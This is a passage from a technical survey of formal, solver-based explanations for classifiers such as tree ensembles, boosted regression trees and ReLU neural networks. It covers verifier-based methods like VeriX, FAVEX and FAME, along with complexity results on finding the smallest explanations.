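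In the worst case, a tree-specific explanation contains every feature. Like a majoritary reason, it can still be the starting point for an exact search, and Audemard and colleagues report that this made minimal explanations faster to compute. Izza and colleagues, who wrote the MaxSAT program that this speeds up, say it typically saves a few seconds but can save more on two-class datasets with thousands of binary features. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) finds tree-specific explanations with a solver based on logic programming.

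An exact check can also use a program written specifically for tree ensembles instead of a general solver. *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023) presents such a program and reports that it is several orders of magnitude faster than existing alternatives.

### Explaining a predicted number

Boosted trees can also be used for regression, which means predicting a number, such as a house price. An explanation would usually have to fix too many features to keep the exact number unchanged. *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Regression Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2023) therefore lets the user choose an interval around the prediction, and an explanation guarantees that the output stays in that interval.

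For example, suppose the lender uses the "approve" score minus the "refuse" score as a credit rating. The applicant's rating is 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5.

| Interval for the rating | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | {1} |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | {1,2} and {1,3} |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | {1,2} |

A narrower interval makes the guarantee more precise but can require more features. A second algorithm solves the reverse problem of finding the smallest interval that contains every possible output under given fixed conditions. For example, if only the income is fixed, the rating can range from 0.2 to 0.7.

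The sufficiency check must now confirm that the output neither rises above the interval nor falls below it. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues first use separate bounds to remove features quickly, then use a MILP solver to make the explanation minimal. They found both algorithms practical for models with many Boolean conditions, but Izza and colleagues point out that the MILP encoding was not compared with SMT or MaxSAT.

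In 2024, Audemard and two colleagues extended the MILP encoding to contrastive explanations of regression models. The solver searches for the smallest change to the input that moves the output as required. The size of a change to a numerical feature depends on how far its value moves, while a change to a categorical feature always counts as 1.

For classifiers, an abductive explanation guarantees the class but not the model's confidence. The lender's applicant is approved by a margin of 0.5, but the margin can shrink to 0.2 if we fix only the income and let the other features vary. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) extends the SMT approach to explain a boosted tree model's confidence as well as its class.

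Explanations can also allow a range of values for each feature. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) uses MaxSAT to find the explanation whose ranges cover the most feature space.

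## Neural networks: MILP encodings and verifiers

A neural network uses layers of neurons to compute a score for each class. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The weighted sums are linear, so they can be used directly in a MILP, and only the ReLUs need an encoding.

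### A ReLU as a binary switch

Ignatiev and colleagues used an encoding by Fischetti and Jo, which splits a neuron's weighted sum t into a positive part y and a negative part s. A binary variable z determines which of the two is zero:

t = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
z = 1 → y ≤ 0
z = 0 → s ≤ 0

If z = 1, the neuron outputs y = 0 and the sum is t = −s, which is zero or negative. If z = 0, then s = 0 and the neuron outputs y = t. Modern MILP solvers accept these if-then constraints directly. Many networks end with a layer that turns the scores into probabilities, but the encoding can omit this layer because it doesn't change which score is highest.

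The following network has two neurons and two inputs between 0 and 4. The neurons' weights come from an example by Ignatiev and colleagues. The outputs are the scores for classes A and B, and the network predicts A if the scores are equal.

score A = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1)
score B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1)

The instance (1,0) scores 1 for A and 2 for B, so the class is B. A counterexample must satisfy

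2x₁ − x₂ − 1 = y₁ − s₁
x₁ + x₂ + 1 = y₂ − s₂
y₁ ≥ y₂

together with the constraints on the two switches. The deletion loop makes two checks:

| Feature tried | Feature still held | Counterexample | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ = 0 | (4,0), with scores 7 and 5 | keep 1 |
| 2 | x₁ = 1 | none | drop 2 |

In the second check, the sum for B is 2 + x₂, which is always positive, so z₂ must be 0 and B scores at least 2. The sum for A is 1 − x₂, which can be positive or negative, so the solver has to consider both values of z₁. With z₁ = 0, A scores at most 1, and with z₁ = 1 it scores 0. Neither reaches 2, so the abductive explanation is {1}.

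Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so twenty of them give about a million. A solver can rule out many cases at once, but the worst-case running time remains exponential.

### The 2019 experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues presented the first experiments in 2019, using networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. On a laptop, they compared the MILP solver CPLEX with Yices, the fastest of four SMT solvers they had tried. The table shows some of the results.

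| Dataset | Features | Mean explanation size | SMT, mean | SMT, slowest | MILP, mean | MILP, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.6 | 0.04 s | 0.10 s | 0.13 s | 0.37 s |
| australian | 14 | 8.8 | 1.38 s | 17.0 s | 0.33 s | 1.43 s |
| cleve | 13 | 8.6 | 3.32 s | 60.7 s | 0.32 s | 0.60 s |
| auto | 25 | 20.0 | 2.69 s | 37.4 s | 0.36 s | 0.76 s |
| backache | 32 | 19.3 | 5.08 s | 22.2 s | 0.85 s | 2.75 s |

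Ignatiev and colleagues write that MILP consistently outperformed SMT. That is true of the harder datasets, but SMT was faster on voting.

Images were much harder. For networks that classified MNIST images as one of two handwritten digits, MILP took an average of 53 seconds per explanation, and SMT found none within an hour. The explanations contained 64% of the 784 pixels on average. They depended visibly on the order in which the deletion loop tested the pixels. When the loop started at the top left corner, it dropped the top of the image and kept the bottom. The resulting explanation is logically correct, but a user learns little from it about why the network classified the image as a 3. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre gave more sensible pictures.

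In 2022, Marques-Silva listed neural networks among the families for which existing algorithms were not efficient in practice, and by 2026 he still saw no improvement in explanations that cover the whole feature space. There may have been a little improvement, since Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, needed only 0.08 seconds per abductive explanation, though for a tiny network with 13 features and 50 hidden neurons. Explaining a simpler surrogate model instead is faster, but the guarantee may not hold for the network itself.

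### Guarantees within a distance

Researchers made progress by asking an easier question. A set of features X is sufficient *within distance ε* if

(∀x ∈ 𝔽) [ (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X, and |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for all i ∉ X) → κ(x) = c ]

A *distance-restricted explanation* is a minimal set of features that, when fixed, guarantees the prediction as long as the free features move by at most ε, rather than ranging over their whole domains. The deletion loop still works because the distance limit only adds a constraint on the inputs considered.

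Each check now tests whether any small change to the free features can change the class. This is a *robustness query*. Researchers had already spent years developing neural-network verifiers to answer such queries, so the deletion loop could use their work.

In exchange, we lose the guarantee for inputs where a free feature moves by more than ε. In the example above, the class changes to A only if x₁ ≥ 2x₂ + 2. With ε = 0.5, x₁ can't exceed 1.5, so the class can't change and the explanation is the empty set. The class still depends on the features, since (4,0) belongs to class A. With ε = 2, the input (3,0) is allowed, and the explanation is {1} again.

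For images with brightness values from 0 to 1, typical experiments use an ε between 0.01 and 0.25. With ε = 0.05, the guarantee doesn't cover changing even one free pixel from black to white. A set that is sufficient over the whole feature space is also sufficient within any distance, but not the other way round. Explanations therefore tend to grow with ε, and sizes from experiments with different ε are not comparable.

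*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) restricts the question further, to a single rival class that the user chooses. In the paper's example, mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit of 60 is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. The program, ViTaX, ranks the features by how strongly they push the network towards the chosen rival, then uses binary search to find how many features from the top of the ranking can vary by ε together without the rival's score reaching that of the predicted class. For 784 pixels, this takes about ten checks. The result doesn't cover other rivals, and the search considers only sets that follow the ranking.

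### How a verifier answers a query

A verifier can return three answers: a proof that the class can't change, a counterexample, or no conclusion. Most modern verifiers combine three techniques.

**Bounds.** The verifier computes a lower bound on the *margin*, the predicted class's score minus the highest rival score. If the bound is positive, the class can't change. The simplest method passes an interval through the network, but it ignores how the scores depend on each other. Suppose we hold x₂ at 0 in the example and let x₁ vary between 0.5 and 1.5. Score A then lies between 0 and 2, and score B between 1.5 and 2.5. The interval method gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 on the margin, which doesn't rule out a change of class. Linear bounds, as in CROWN, keep the scores as expressions in x₁. The margin is then (x₁ + 1) − (2x₁ − 1) = 2 − x₁, which is at least 0.5, so the class can't change.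 If a ReLU's sum can be positive or negative, linear bounds have to enclose its bend between straight lines, so they become approximate too.

**Attacks.** The verifier also searches for a counterexample directly, by changing the input step by step in the direction that reduces the margin.

**Branching.** If neither technique settles the query, the verifier picks a ReLU whose sign is still undetermined and treats the two signs as separate cases. Each case has tighter bounds, and the verifier splits again if necessary. Each split matches the two settings of the binary switch in the MILP encoding, and repeated splitting can take exponential time.

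A verifier that uses only bounds is *incomplete*, because it may fail to prove something true. One that also branches is complete if given enough time, but not under a time limit. An explanation computed with an incomplete verifier still guarantees the class but may not be minimal, as with a solver that runs out of time. In the example with ε = 0.5, the loop can't free feature 1 using interval bounds alone, so it returns {1}, although the empty set is sufficient.

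### VeriX and VeriX+

VeriX (2023) runs the deletion loop with the verifier Marabou. It measures how sensitive the network's output is to each feature and starts by trying to drop the features that affect it least. Its successor VeriX+, by Wu and colleagues, ranks each feature by how low the predicted class's score could fall if only that feature varied. It also tests half of the remaining features at a time, as described earlier.

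In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) compared these orders using their own verifier. For a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons that classifies traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, explanations averaged 737 features with the VeriX order and 357 with the VeriX+ order. On MNIST, the averages were 91 and 72 pixels, respectively.

They also proposed ranking features by the margin instead of the predicted class's score, because the prediction changes only when another class scores higher. The gains over VeriX+ were small. On a network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the new order reduced the average explanation from 223 features to 204. On MNIST it was sometimes slightly worse.

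Another way to speed up the checks is to run them on a smaller network. Ignatiev and colleagues suggested this in 2019, and Bassan, Elboher and colleagues developed it in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025). Their method, called *abstraction and refinement*, merges neurons to obtain a reduced network whose possible outputs include those of the original, so a set of features that is sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original. If the reduced network has a counterexample, the merging may have caused it, so the method restores some of the detail and tries again.

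### FAVEX and its new definition

When a check times out, the usual response is to keep the feature and hold it fixed in all later checks. De Palma and colleagues show that this can work badly on large networks. They tested CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters, with a limit of 60 seconds per check. On MNIST, computing an explanation took four hours on average, and the result contained 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier found no counterexamples, so every pixel was kept because its check was inconclusive, and the explanations don't show that the decision depended on any of them.

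They therefore changed the definition of an explanation. A *verifier-optimal* explanation divides the features into three groups:

- **Invariants:** the verifier proves that the class stays the same when all of them vary together.
- **Unknowns:** the verifier reaches no conclusion when they vary along with the invariants.
- **Counterfactuals:** the verifier finds a counterexample when any one of them varies along with the invariants and unknowns.

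The explanation consists of the unknowns and the counterfactuals. The unknowns, however, stay free in later checks, so more features can change at once and counterexamples are much easier to find.

The table compares the two definitions, using the program FAVEX for both. CNN-3 is a smaller network with about 25,000 ReLUs. The averages cover ten images for CNN-3 and only three for CNN-7.

| Network and dataset | ε | Old definition: features | Time | New definition: features | Of these, counterfactuals | Time |
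|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 0.25 | 248 | 45 min | 255 | 160 | 10 min |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 | 150 min | 462 | 210 | 19 min |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 0.25 | 452 | 239 min | 457 | 207 | 74 min |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 425 min | 733 | 467 | 109 min |

The old definition produced no counterexamples in any of the four cases. Explanations under the new definition were three to eight times faster to compute and only slightly larger. In one MNIST image, the counterfactual pixels showed a recognisable way of turning the digit into another.

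Holding the whole explanation fixed still guarantees the class within ε. But a counterfactual feature is not necessarily needed in the explanation, because its counterexample may also depend on changes to the unknowns. De Palma and colleagues illustrate the two definitions with a breast-cancer classifier that has nine features. Under the old definition, the explanation is {6,7,9}, and the verifier proves that feature 8 can be free. Under the new one, feature 7 is unknown and stays free, so the verifier finds a counterexample for feature 8 and the explanation becomes {6,7,8,9}. Feature 8 is then among the counterfactuals, the group that is supposed to matter most, even though features 6, 7 and 9 are sufficient without it.

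This example also violates the paper's own definition, which requires that the verifier can't prove the class safe when any feature from the explanation is added to the invariants. The verifier can prove it safe when feature 8 is added. The two definitions coincide if the verifier always reaches a conclusion.

### What makes FAVEX faster

Successive checks in the deletion loop differ by only one or a few features, and FAVEX takes advantage of this in three ways.

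FAVEX starts by testing large groups of features and halves a group when the verifier can't prove that it is safe to free. Each group check gets a tenth of the usual time limit. Once FAVEX reaches a single feature it can't free, it tests all the remaining features individually. FAVEX tests the features most likely to be irrelevant first, so large irrelevant groups are rare after that point.

The verifier stores the final branches from one check and starts the next check from them, instead of choosing all the ReLU splits again.

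After each search for a counterexample, FAVEX starts the next one from the input that came closest to changing the class and varies only the newly freed feature.

The following table shows average times per image. All three methods use the same verifier. The first five rows use the old definition and 100 images each, and the last two use the new definition. FC-10 and FC-50 each have two hidden layers, with 10 and 50 neurons per layer respectively.

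| Network and dataset | ε | Features in the explanation (FAVEX) | One at a time, as in VeriX | Halving, as in VeriX+ | FAVEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-10, MNIST | 0.1 | 71 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| FC-10, GTSRB | 0.05 | 352 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| FC-50, MNIST | 0.2 | 83 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| FC-50, GTSRB | 0.1 | 287 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| FC-50, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 204 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |
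| CNN-7, MNIST | 0.25 | 457 | 7,980 s | 9,165 s | 4,447 s |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 733 | 6,869 s | 8,284 s | 6,533 s |

On the small networks, FAVEX is up to 16 times faster than halving alone. For FC-50 on GTSRB, reusing branches reduced the time from 477 to 275 seconds, adding the near-miss search reduced it to 55, and adding the fallback reduced it to 30.

Much of this advantage disappears on CNN-7. Halving is slower there than testing features individually, because the explanations contain so many features that most groups have to be split into single features anyway. Reusing branches hardly helps either, since with 230,000 ReLUs a split that was useful in one check is unlikely to be useful in the next. On CIFAR-10, FAVEX is only 5% faster than the simplest method.

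An explanation for CNN-7 therefore still takes between one and two hours, even though the network's developers trained it specifically so that a verifier could prove its robustness. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are small compared with those in many real applications. They tested only ReLU networks for images, and expect that discrete inputs such as text may require substantial changes.

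### FAME: many features from one set of bounds

Halving still depends on a good order of the features. *FAME* frees many features at once without fixing an order in advance. It can't free every feature that passes an individual test, because features that pass separately may fail together. For example, the lender from earlier would still approve the applicant if either the property or the guarantor were missing, but not if both were missing.

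Instead, FAME uses the linear bounds themselves, where earlier methods used only the verifier's final answer. For each rival class i, CROWN gives a linear function that is never below the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. If the features in a set A are free, this difference is at most

bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ (over j in A)

where bᵢ is the value of the linear function at the instance and cᵢⱼ is the most that feature j can add to it. If the total is negative for every rival, freeing all of A is safe. This is the slack rule for linear classifiers again, except that the linear function is now a bound on the network and not the network itself. The rule takes into account everything the features in A could do together.

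To free as many features as possible, FAME has to respect one budget for each rival, which makes this a knapsack problem with several limits. It is NP-hard in general, so FAME uses a greedy method. In an example from the paper, the budgets for two rivals are 10 and 20:

| Feature | Cost for rival 1 | Cost for rival 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
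| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME frees feature 3 first and then feature 1, which brings the costs to 5 and 11. Freeing feature 2 as well would raise the cost for the first rival to 12, so feature 2 stays in the explanation. In the experiments, a single round of the greedy method ran 9 to 12 times faster than a MILP solver that found the best choice. The greedy method's explanations had fewer than nine extra features on average.

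The bounds are loose if they allow for changes to every feature. FAME therefore computes them under the assumption that at most m features change, which is enough to free a batch of up to m features. It tries every value of m and keeps the largest batch. Then it computes new bounds in which that batch is free and at most m others may change, and repeats until it finds no more features to free. Finally, it tests the remaining features one at a time with CROWN, so it still depends on a feature order in this last pass.

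FAME's explanation is minimal only relative to the bounds. To make it truly minimal, FAME can pass it to VeriX+. Adversarial attacks reduce the work beforehand by finding features that have to stay in the explanation. A feature has to stay if freeing it in addition to those already freed produces a counterexample, and the program can test all features for this in parallel. It can't free features in parallel the same way, because two features that are safe to free separately may not be safe to free together.

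The main experiments ran on a laptop processor and used four small networks from the VeriX+ experiments, with an ε of 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB. The table shows average explanation sizes and times.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
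| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

FAME alone was faster on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on the last one. Its explanations were also smaller on three of the four, even though VeriX+'s explanations are minimal and FAME's may not be. This is possible because the two programs drop features in different orders and so arrive at different explanations. On the fully connected GTSRB network, FAME's explanations were larger, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller.

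The difference between the last two columns is the number of redundant features that the incomplete bounds left in. On average, attacks left 104 features undecided on the convolutional MNIST network, but VeriX+ could remove only about nine. On the other three networks, it removed fewer than one on average. The explanations computed with incomplete bounds were therefore nearly minimal on these small networks.

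This drawback is probably greater on deeper networks, where the bounds are looser. FAME's largest test used ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with two residual blocks, and an ε of 2/255. It ran on an A100 GPU, which suits the method because the bounds for all features can be computed in parallel. VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round of FAME freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated tightening raised the average to 476 and took 32 minutes per image.

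That would leave 548 pixels in the explanation. However, the paper reports that the complete method, which includes the final pass, frees only 241 pixels on average. The final pass can only free more pixels, so the two averages presumably cover different images. Nobody knows how many of the remaining pixels are redundant, because no exact verifier could check.

### Relative minimality

An incomplete verifier may fail on one query and then succeed on a harder one, for example because it happens to split more useful ReLUs. The deletion loop may therefore have to retest features it kept, which is never necessary with an exact check. FAME's final pass does this by starting again from the beginning after each feature it frees.

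Small signs of this appear in the FAVEX experiments. With the same order and an exact check, testing features individually and in groups must give the same explanation, but for FC-50 on GTSRB, the average size varied between 286.99 and 287.02 features depending on the method. The method had a much larger effect on the number of counterexamples found on CNN-7 with MNIST. FAVEX found counterexamples for 207 pixels per image, compared with 142 when the program tested pixels individually without its shortcuts.

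An explanation computed with an incomplete verifier depends on the network, the verifier, the time limit and even the speed of the computer. A feature in the explanation is necessary for the decision only if some counterexample differs from the original input in just that feature and features left out of the explanation.

### Space explanations: one query instead of one per feature

Labbaf and colleagues avoid the deletion loop, and their guarantees have no distance limit. A *space explanation* is any formula over the features that guarantees the class wherever the formula holds. It can relate features to each other, while an abductive explanation only fixes individual values.

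The method makes a single query with every feature held at the instance's value, and asks for an input with another class. The answer is always that none exists. The solver reaches this answer quickly because all the inputs are fixed, and the useful information is in its proof. From the proof, the solver derives a *Craig interpolant*, a formula with three properties:

- The instance satisfies it.
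- No input that satisfies it has another class.
- It mentions only the features, and none of the network's internal variables.

For the two-input network, the abductive explanation of (1,0) is x₁ = 1. An interpolant might be x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 1.5, which also guarantees class B because class A needs x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 2. The interpolant covers far more inputs than the abductive explanation and shows that a higher x₂ offsets a higher x₁, which no set of fixed features can express.

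The table compares the methods on a classifier of heart-attack risk with 13 features and 50 hidden neurons. Interval explanations start from an abductive explanation and widen each fixed value to a range.

| Type of explanation | Solver calls | Mean time | Features no longer fixed to one value | Equations and inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 13 | 0.08 s | 38% | 8.1 |
| Interval | 40 | 0.53 s | 79% | 9.3 |
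| Space | 1 | 0.04 s | 100% | 51 |

For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons, computing a space explanation took about ten seconds. The network has ten times as many neurons as the largest networks of 2019, and the guarantee still covers the whole feature space. However, unlike the other kind of explanation, a space explanation doesn't identify a small set of responsible features. Its size also depends heavily on how the solver derives the interpolant. On MNIST, one method gave formulas with 209 inequalities and another gave over 67,000. A third method returned the instance itself, which is a correct explanation but a useless one.

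Labbaf and colleagues can shorten a formula by removing inequalities that the guarantee doesn't need, but this requires repeated checks again. For the heart-attack classifier, removing every redundant inequality reduced the average number of inequalities from 51 to 3.8 but increased the time from 0.04 to 17 seconds. For a network with three small hidden layers that estimates obesity levels, the same reduction didn't finish within two hours for 50 instances.

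## Smallest explanations are harder than minimal ones

The deletion loop returns an explanation from which no feature can be removed, but a different explanation may be shorter. For the linear score 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 2.5 and the instance (1,1,1), the abductive explanations are {1} and {2,3}. If the loop tries feature 1 first, it drops that feature, because features 2 and 3 guarantee the positive class without it. The loop then has to keep both and returns {2,3}. It can't reach {1} from there because it never adds back a feature it has dropped.

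The difference in size between a minimal explanation and a smallest one can be as large as the number of features allows. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if x₁ = 1 or if 99 other features are all 1. When every feature is 1, the smallest explanation is x₁ alone, but the other 99 features together are also a minimal explanation.

Given a suitable order, the loop can return any explanation, including a smallest one. For linear classifiers with two classes, sorting by loss gives an order that leads to a smallest explanation. For most other families, finding such an order is as hard as finding a smallest explanation.

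### The hitting-set algorithm

Every abductive explanation hits every contrastive one, so a smallest abductive explanation is a smallest hitting set of the contrastive explanations. There may be far too many of those to list. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore collect only the ones they need:

1. Propose a smallest set of features that hits every set collected so far. At the start, this is the empty set.
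2. Check whether the proposed set is sufficient. If it is, return it.
3. If it isn't, take the counterexample, add the set of features that changed to the collection, and go back to step 1.

For the linear score, the search might go like this:

| Sets collected so far | Proposed set | Counterexample | Features that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ∅ | (0,0,0) | {1,2,3} |
| {1,2,3} | {2} | (0,1,0) | {1,3} |
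| {1,2,3}, {1,3} | {3} | (0,0,1) | {1,2} |
| {1,2,3}, {1,3}, {1,2} | {1} | none | |

In the second row, {1} and {3} would have been equally good proposals, and a luckier choice would have ended the search sooner.

The answer is correct because a sufficient set must contain at least one of the features that changed in each counterexample. Otherwise the counterexample would agree with the instance on the whole set and still have another class. Every sufficient set therefore hits all the collected sets of changed features and is at least as large as the proposed set. The search ends because each new set of changed features shares no feature with the proposal it refuted, so the algorithm never makes the same proposal twice, but it may need exponentially many rounds.

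Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so Ignatiev and colleagues use a MaxSAT solver to generate each proposal and a MILP or SMT solver to check it. Reducing each set of changed features to a contrastive explanation before adding it takes extra checks but rules out more proposals. The size of the current proposal is also a lower bound on the size of any explanation, so if the deletion loop has already found an explanation with five features, the search can stop as soon as a proposal contains five.

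We can find a smallest *contrastive* explanation by solving one MaxSAT problem, as in the lending example, because we need only one input that has another class and differs from the instance in as few features as possible. This doesn't work for abductive explanations, because a single input can't show that the decision will stay the same while the explanation's features are fixed.

### How the difficulty changes between families

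To decide whether an abductive explanation with at most k features exists, we can guess a set of at most k features and check whether it is an explanation. The problem is therefore in NP if the check takes polynomial time, and in Σ₂ᴾ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, if the check is in coNP. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) showed that the problem is NP-complete for decision trees, Σ₂ᴾ-complete for neural networks, and solvable in polynomial time for linear models. The table combines these results with later ones for other families.

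| Family | Sufficiency check | Smallest contrastive | Smallest abductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers, two classes | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision trees | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Monotonic neural networks | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbour, k = 1, Hamming | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, fixed k ≥ 3, Hamming | coNP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
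| Random forests | coNP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Neural networks | coNP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

**Decision trees.** A tree's contrastive explanations can be listed in polynomial time, so we only need to pick the shortest. Barceló and colleagues give a method that also works for decision graphs, which can have too many paths to list, if no path tests a feature twice. The method gives each leaf the value 0 if its class differs from the instance's and infinity otherwise. It then works upwards, giving each node either the value of the child that matches the instance or one plus the value of the other child, whichever is smaller. The root's value is the smallest number of features that must change to get a different class.

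Barceló and colleagues prove that smallest abductive explanations of trees are hard with a fairly intricate construction, but there is a simpler one. To find a smallest hitting set of E₁, …, Eₙ, we give each set Eⱼ an extra feature yⱼ and build a tree that tests y₁, y₂ and so on in turn. If yⱼ is 0, the tree tests the features in Eⱼ and outputs 0 only if all of them are 0. In every other case it outputs 1. For the instance in which every feature is 1, the path to class 0 for Eⱼ has the blocking set Eⱼ ∪ {yⱼ}. An explanation never needs yⱼ, because any feature from Eⱼ can replace it. A smallest explanation therefore has the same size as a smallest hitting set.

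**Monotonic neural networks.** El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022), in *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that both kinds of smallest explanation are NP-complete for monotonic networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. They also claim that a greedy algorithm solves both problems in polynomial time if the neurons use a continuous function such as the ReLU. That can't be right unless P equals NP. Their algorithm ranks the features once, by how far each of them alone moves the score, and then holds them in that order until the class is certain. Consider this network with inputs between 0 and 1:

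score = 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₃ + x₄ − 1)

It predicts class 1 if the score is at least 1, and the instance is (0,0,0,0). Fixing one feature from each pair at 0 guarantees class 0, so {1,3} is a smallest explanation. The algorithm ranks features 1 and 2 first because fixing either one lowers the highest possible score from 3 to 1. It therefore fixes both and returns three features, although feature 2 adds nothing once feature 1 is fixed. The error in the proof is the assumption that the features have the same relative importance in every hidden neuron.

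The same idea shows that the problem is hard for ReLU networks. Given a graph, we can build a network that has one neuron max(0, xᵤ + xᵥ − 1) for each edge and adds up the neurons' outputs. A smallest explanation of the all-zero input is then a smallest set of nodes that touches every edge. Finding such a set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

For nearest neighbours with k = 1, Barceló and colleagues found that a smallest explanation is NP-hard to compute, although a minimal one takes polynomial time. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) proved the Σ₂ᴾ result for forests in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*. For neural networks, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) extends the hardness proof to real-valued inputs and to guarantees that hold only within a given distance.

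### Settling for nearly the smallest

For decision trees, a greedy method can approximate the smallest explanation. It repeatedly holds the feature that appears in the most blocking sets not yet hit. With n blocking sets, the resulting explanation is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the smallest size, which is about 5.2 times for n = 100. Because the construction above preserves sizes, the known limit for hitting sets also applies to trees. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor much better than the natural logarithm of n.

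For neural networks and forests, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an explanation within any factor of the smallest size unless P equals NP. A constant classifier's smallest explanation has size zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so such an algorithm would have to recognise constant classifiers, which is a hard problem.

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues prove a similar result for probabilistic explanations of a single decision, even when the data consist of one point. They find global explanations much easier to approximate. A global explanation is one set of features for the whole classifier, and it only has to preserve or change the class with a given probability, averaged over all inputs. Adding a feature to the set never lowers this average, although it can lower the probability for a single decision.

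If the features are independent, the average for global contrastive explanations also has diminishing returns, so a feature adds less to a large set than to a small one. Adding the most useful feature at each step then gives a set within a factor of O(ln |D|) of the smallest, where |D| is the number of data points. For global abductive explanations, returns increase because a feature may be useful only together with others. The guarantee then has an extra term that grows as the returns become more uneven. These results cover neural networks and forests, but not explanations of single decisions, such as why one particular application failed.

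### How much shorter they are in practice

Ignatiev and colleagues compared minimal and smallest explanations on their networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. The table shows six of the nine datasets for which they could compute both, with the times for MILP.

| Dataset | Features | Minimal, mean size | Smallest, mean size | Minimal, mean time | Smallest, mean time | Smallest, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
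| glass | 9 | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.15 s | 0.29 s | 2.5 s |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 s | 5.14 s | 39.1 s |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 8.13 | 7.09 | 0.15 s | 1.01 s | 8.1 s |
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 s | 0.25 s | 1.8 s |
| spect | 22 | 7.31 | 6.44 | 0.07 s | 0.67 s | 10.7 s |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 s | 2.89 s | 22.2 s |

Over all nine datasets, the smallest explanations were on average 0.8 features shorter than minimal ones and took 2 to 48 times as long to compute. They contained 52.6% of the features, compared with 58.2% for minimal ones. The paper's figure of 60.5% for minimal explanations includes three datasets on which the search for smallest explanations ran out of time. On MNIST images, the search found no smallest explanation within an hour.

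Audemard and colleagues tried to find smallest explanations for random forests on 250 instances from each of 15 datasets, with a limit of ten minutes per instance. They succeeded for only 10 of the 3,750 instances, all from one dataset.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) computed smallest distance-restricted explanations for models that add up one small network per feature, in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*. With two classes, knowing the order of the losses is enough for the slack rule to give a smallest explanation. The program encloses each loss in an interval and uses a verifier to narrow the intervals until no two overlap. It can do this for all the features in parallel. A binary search over the sorted features then finds how many to hold, using a logarithmic number of checks on the whole model.

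| Dataset | Smallest | Deletion loop, fixed order | Deletion loop, least sensitive features first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

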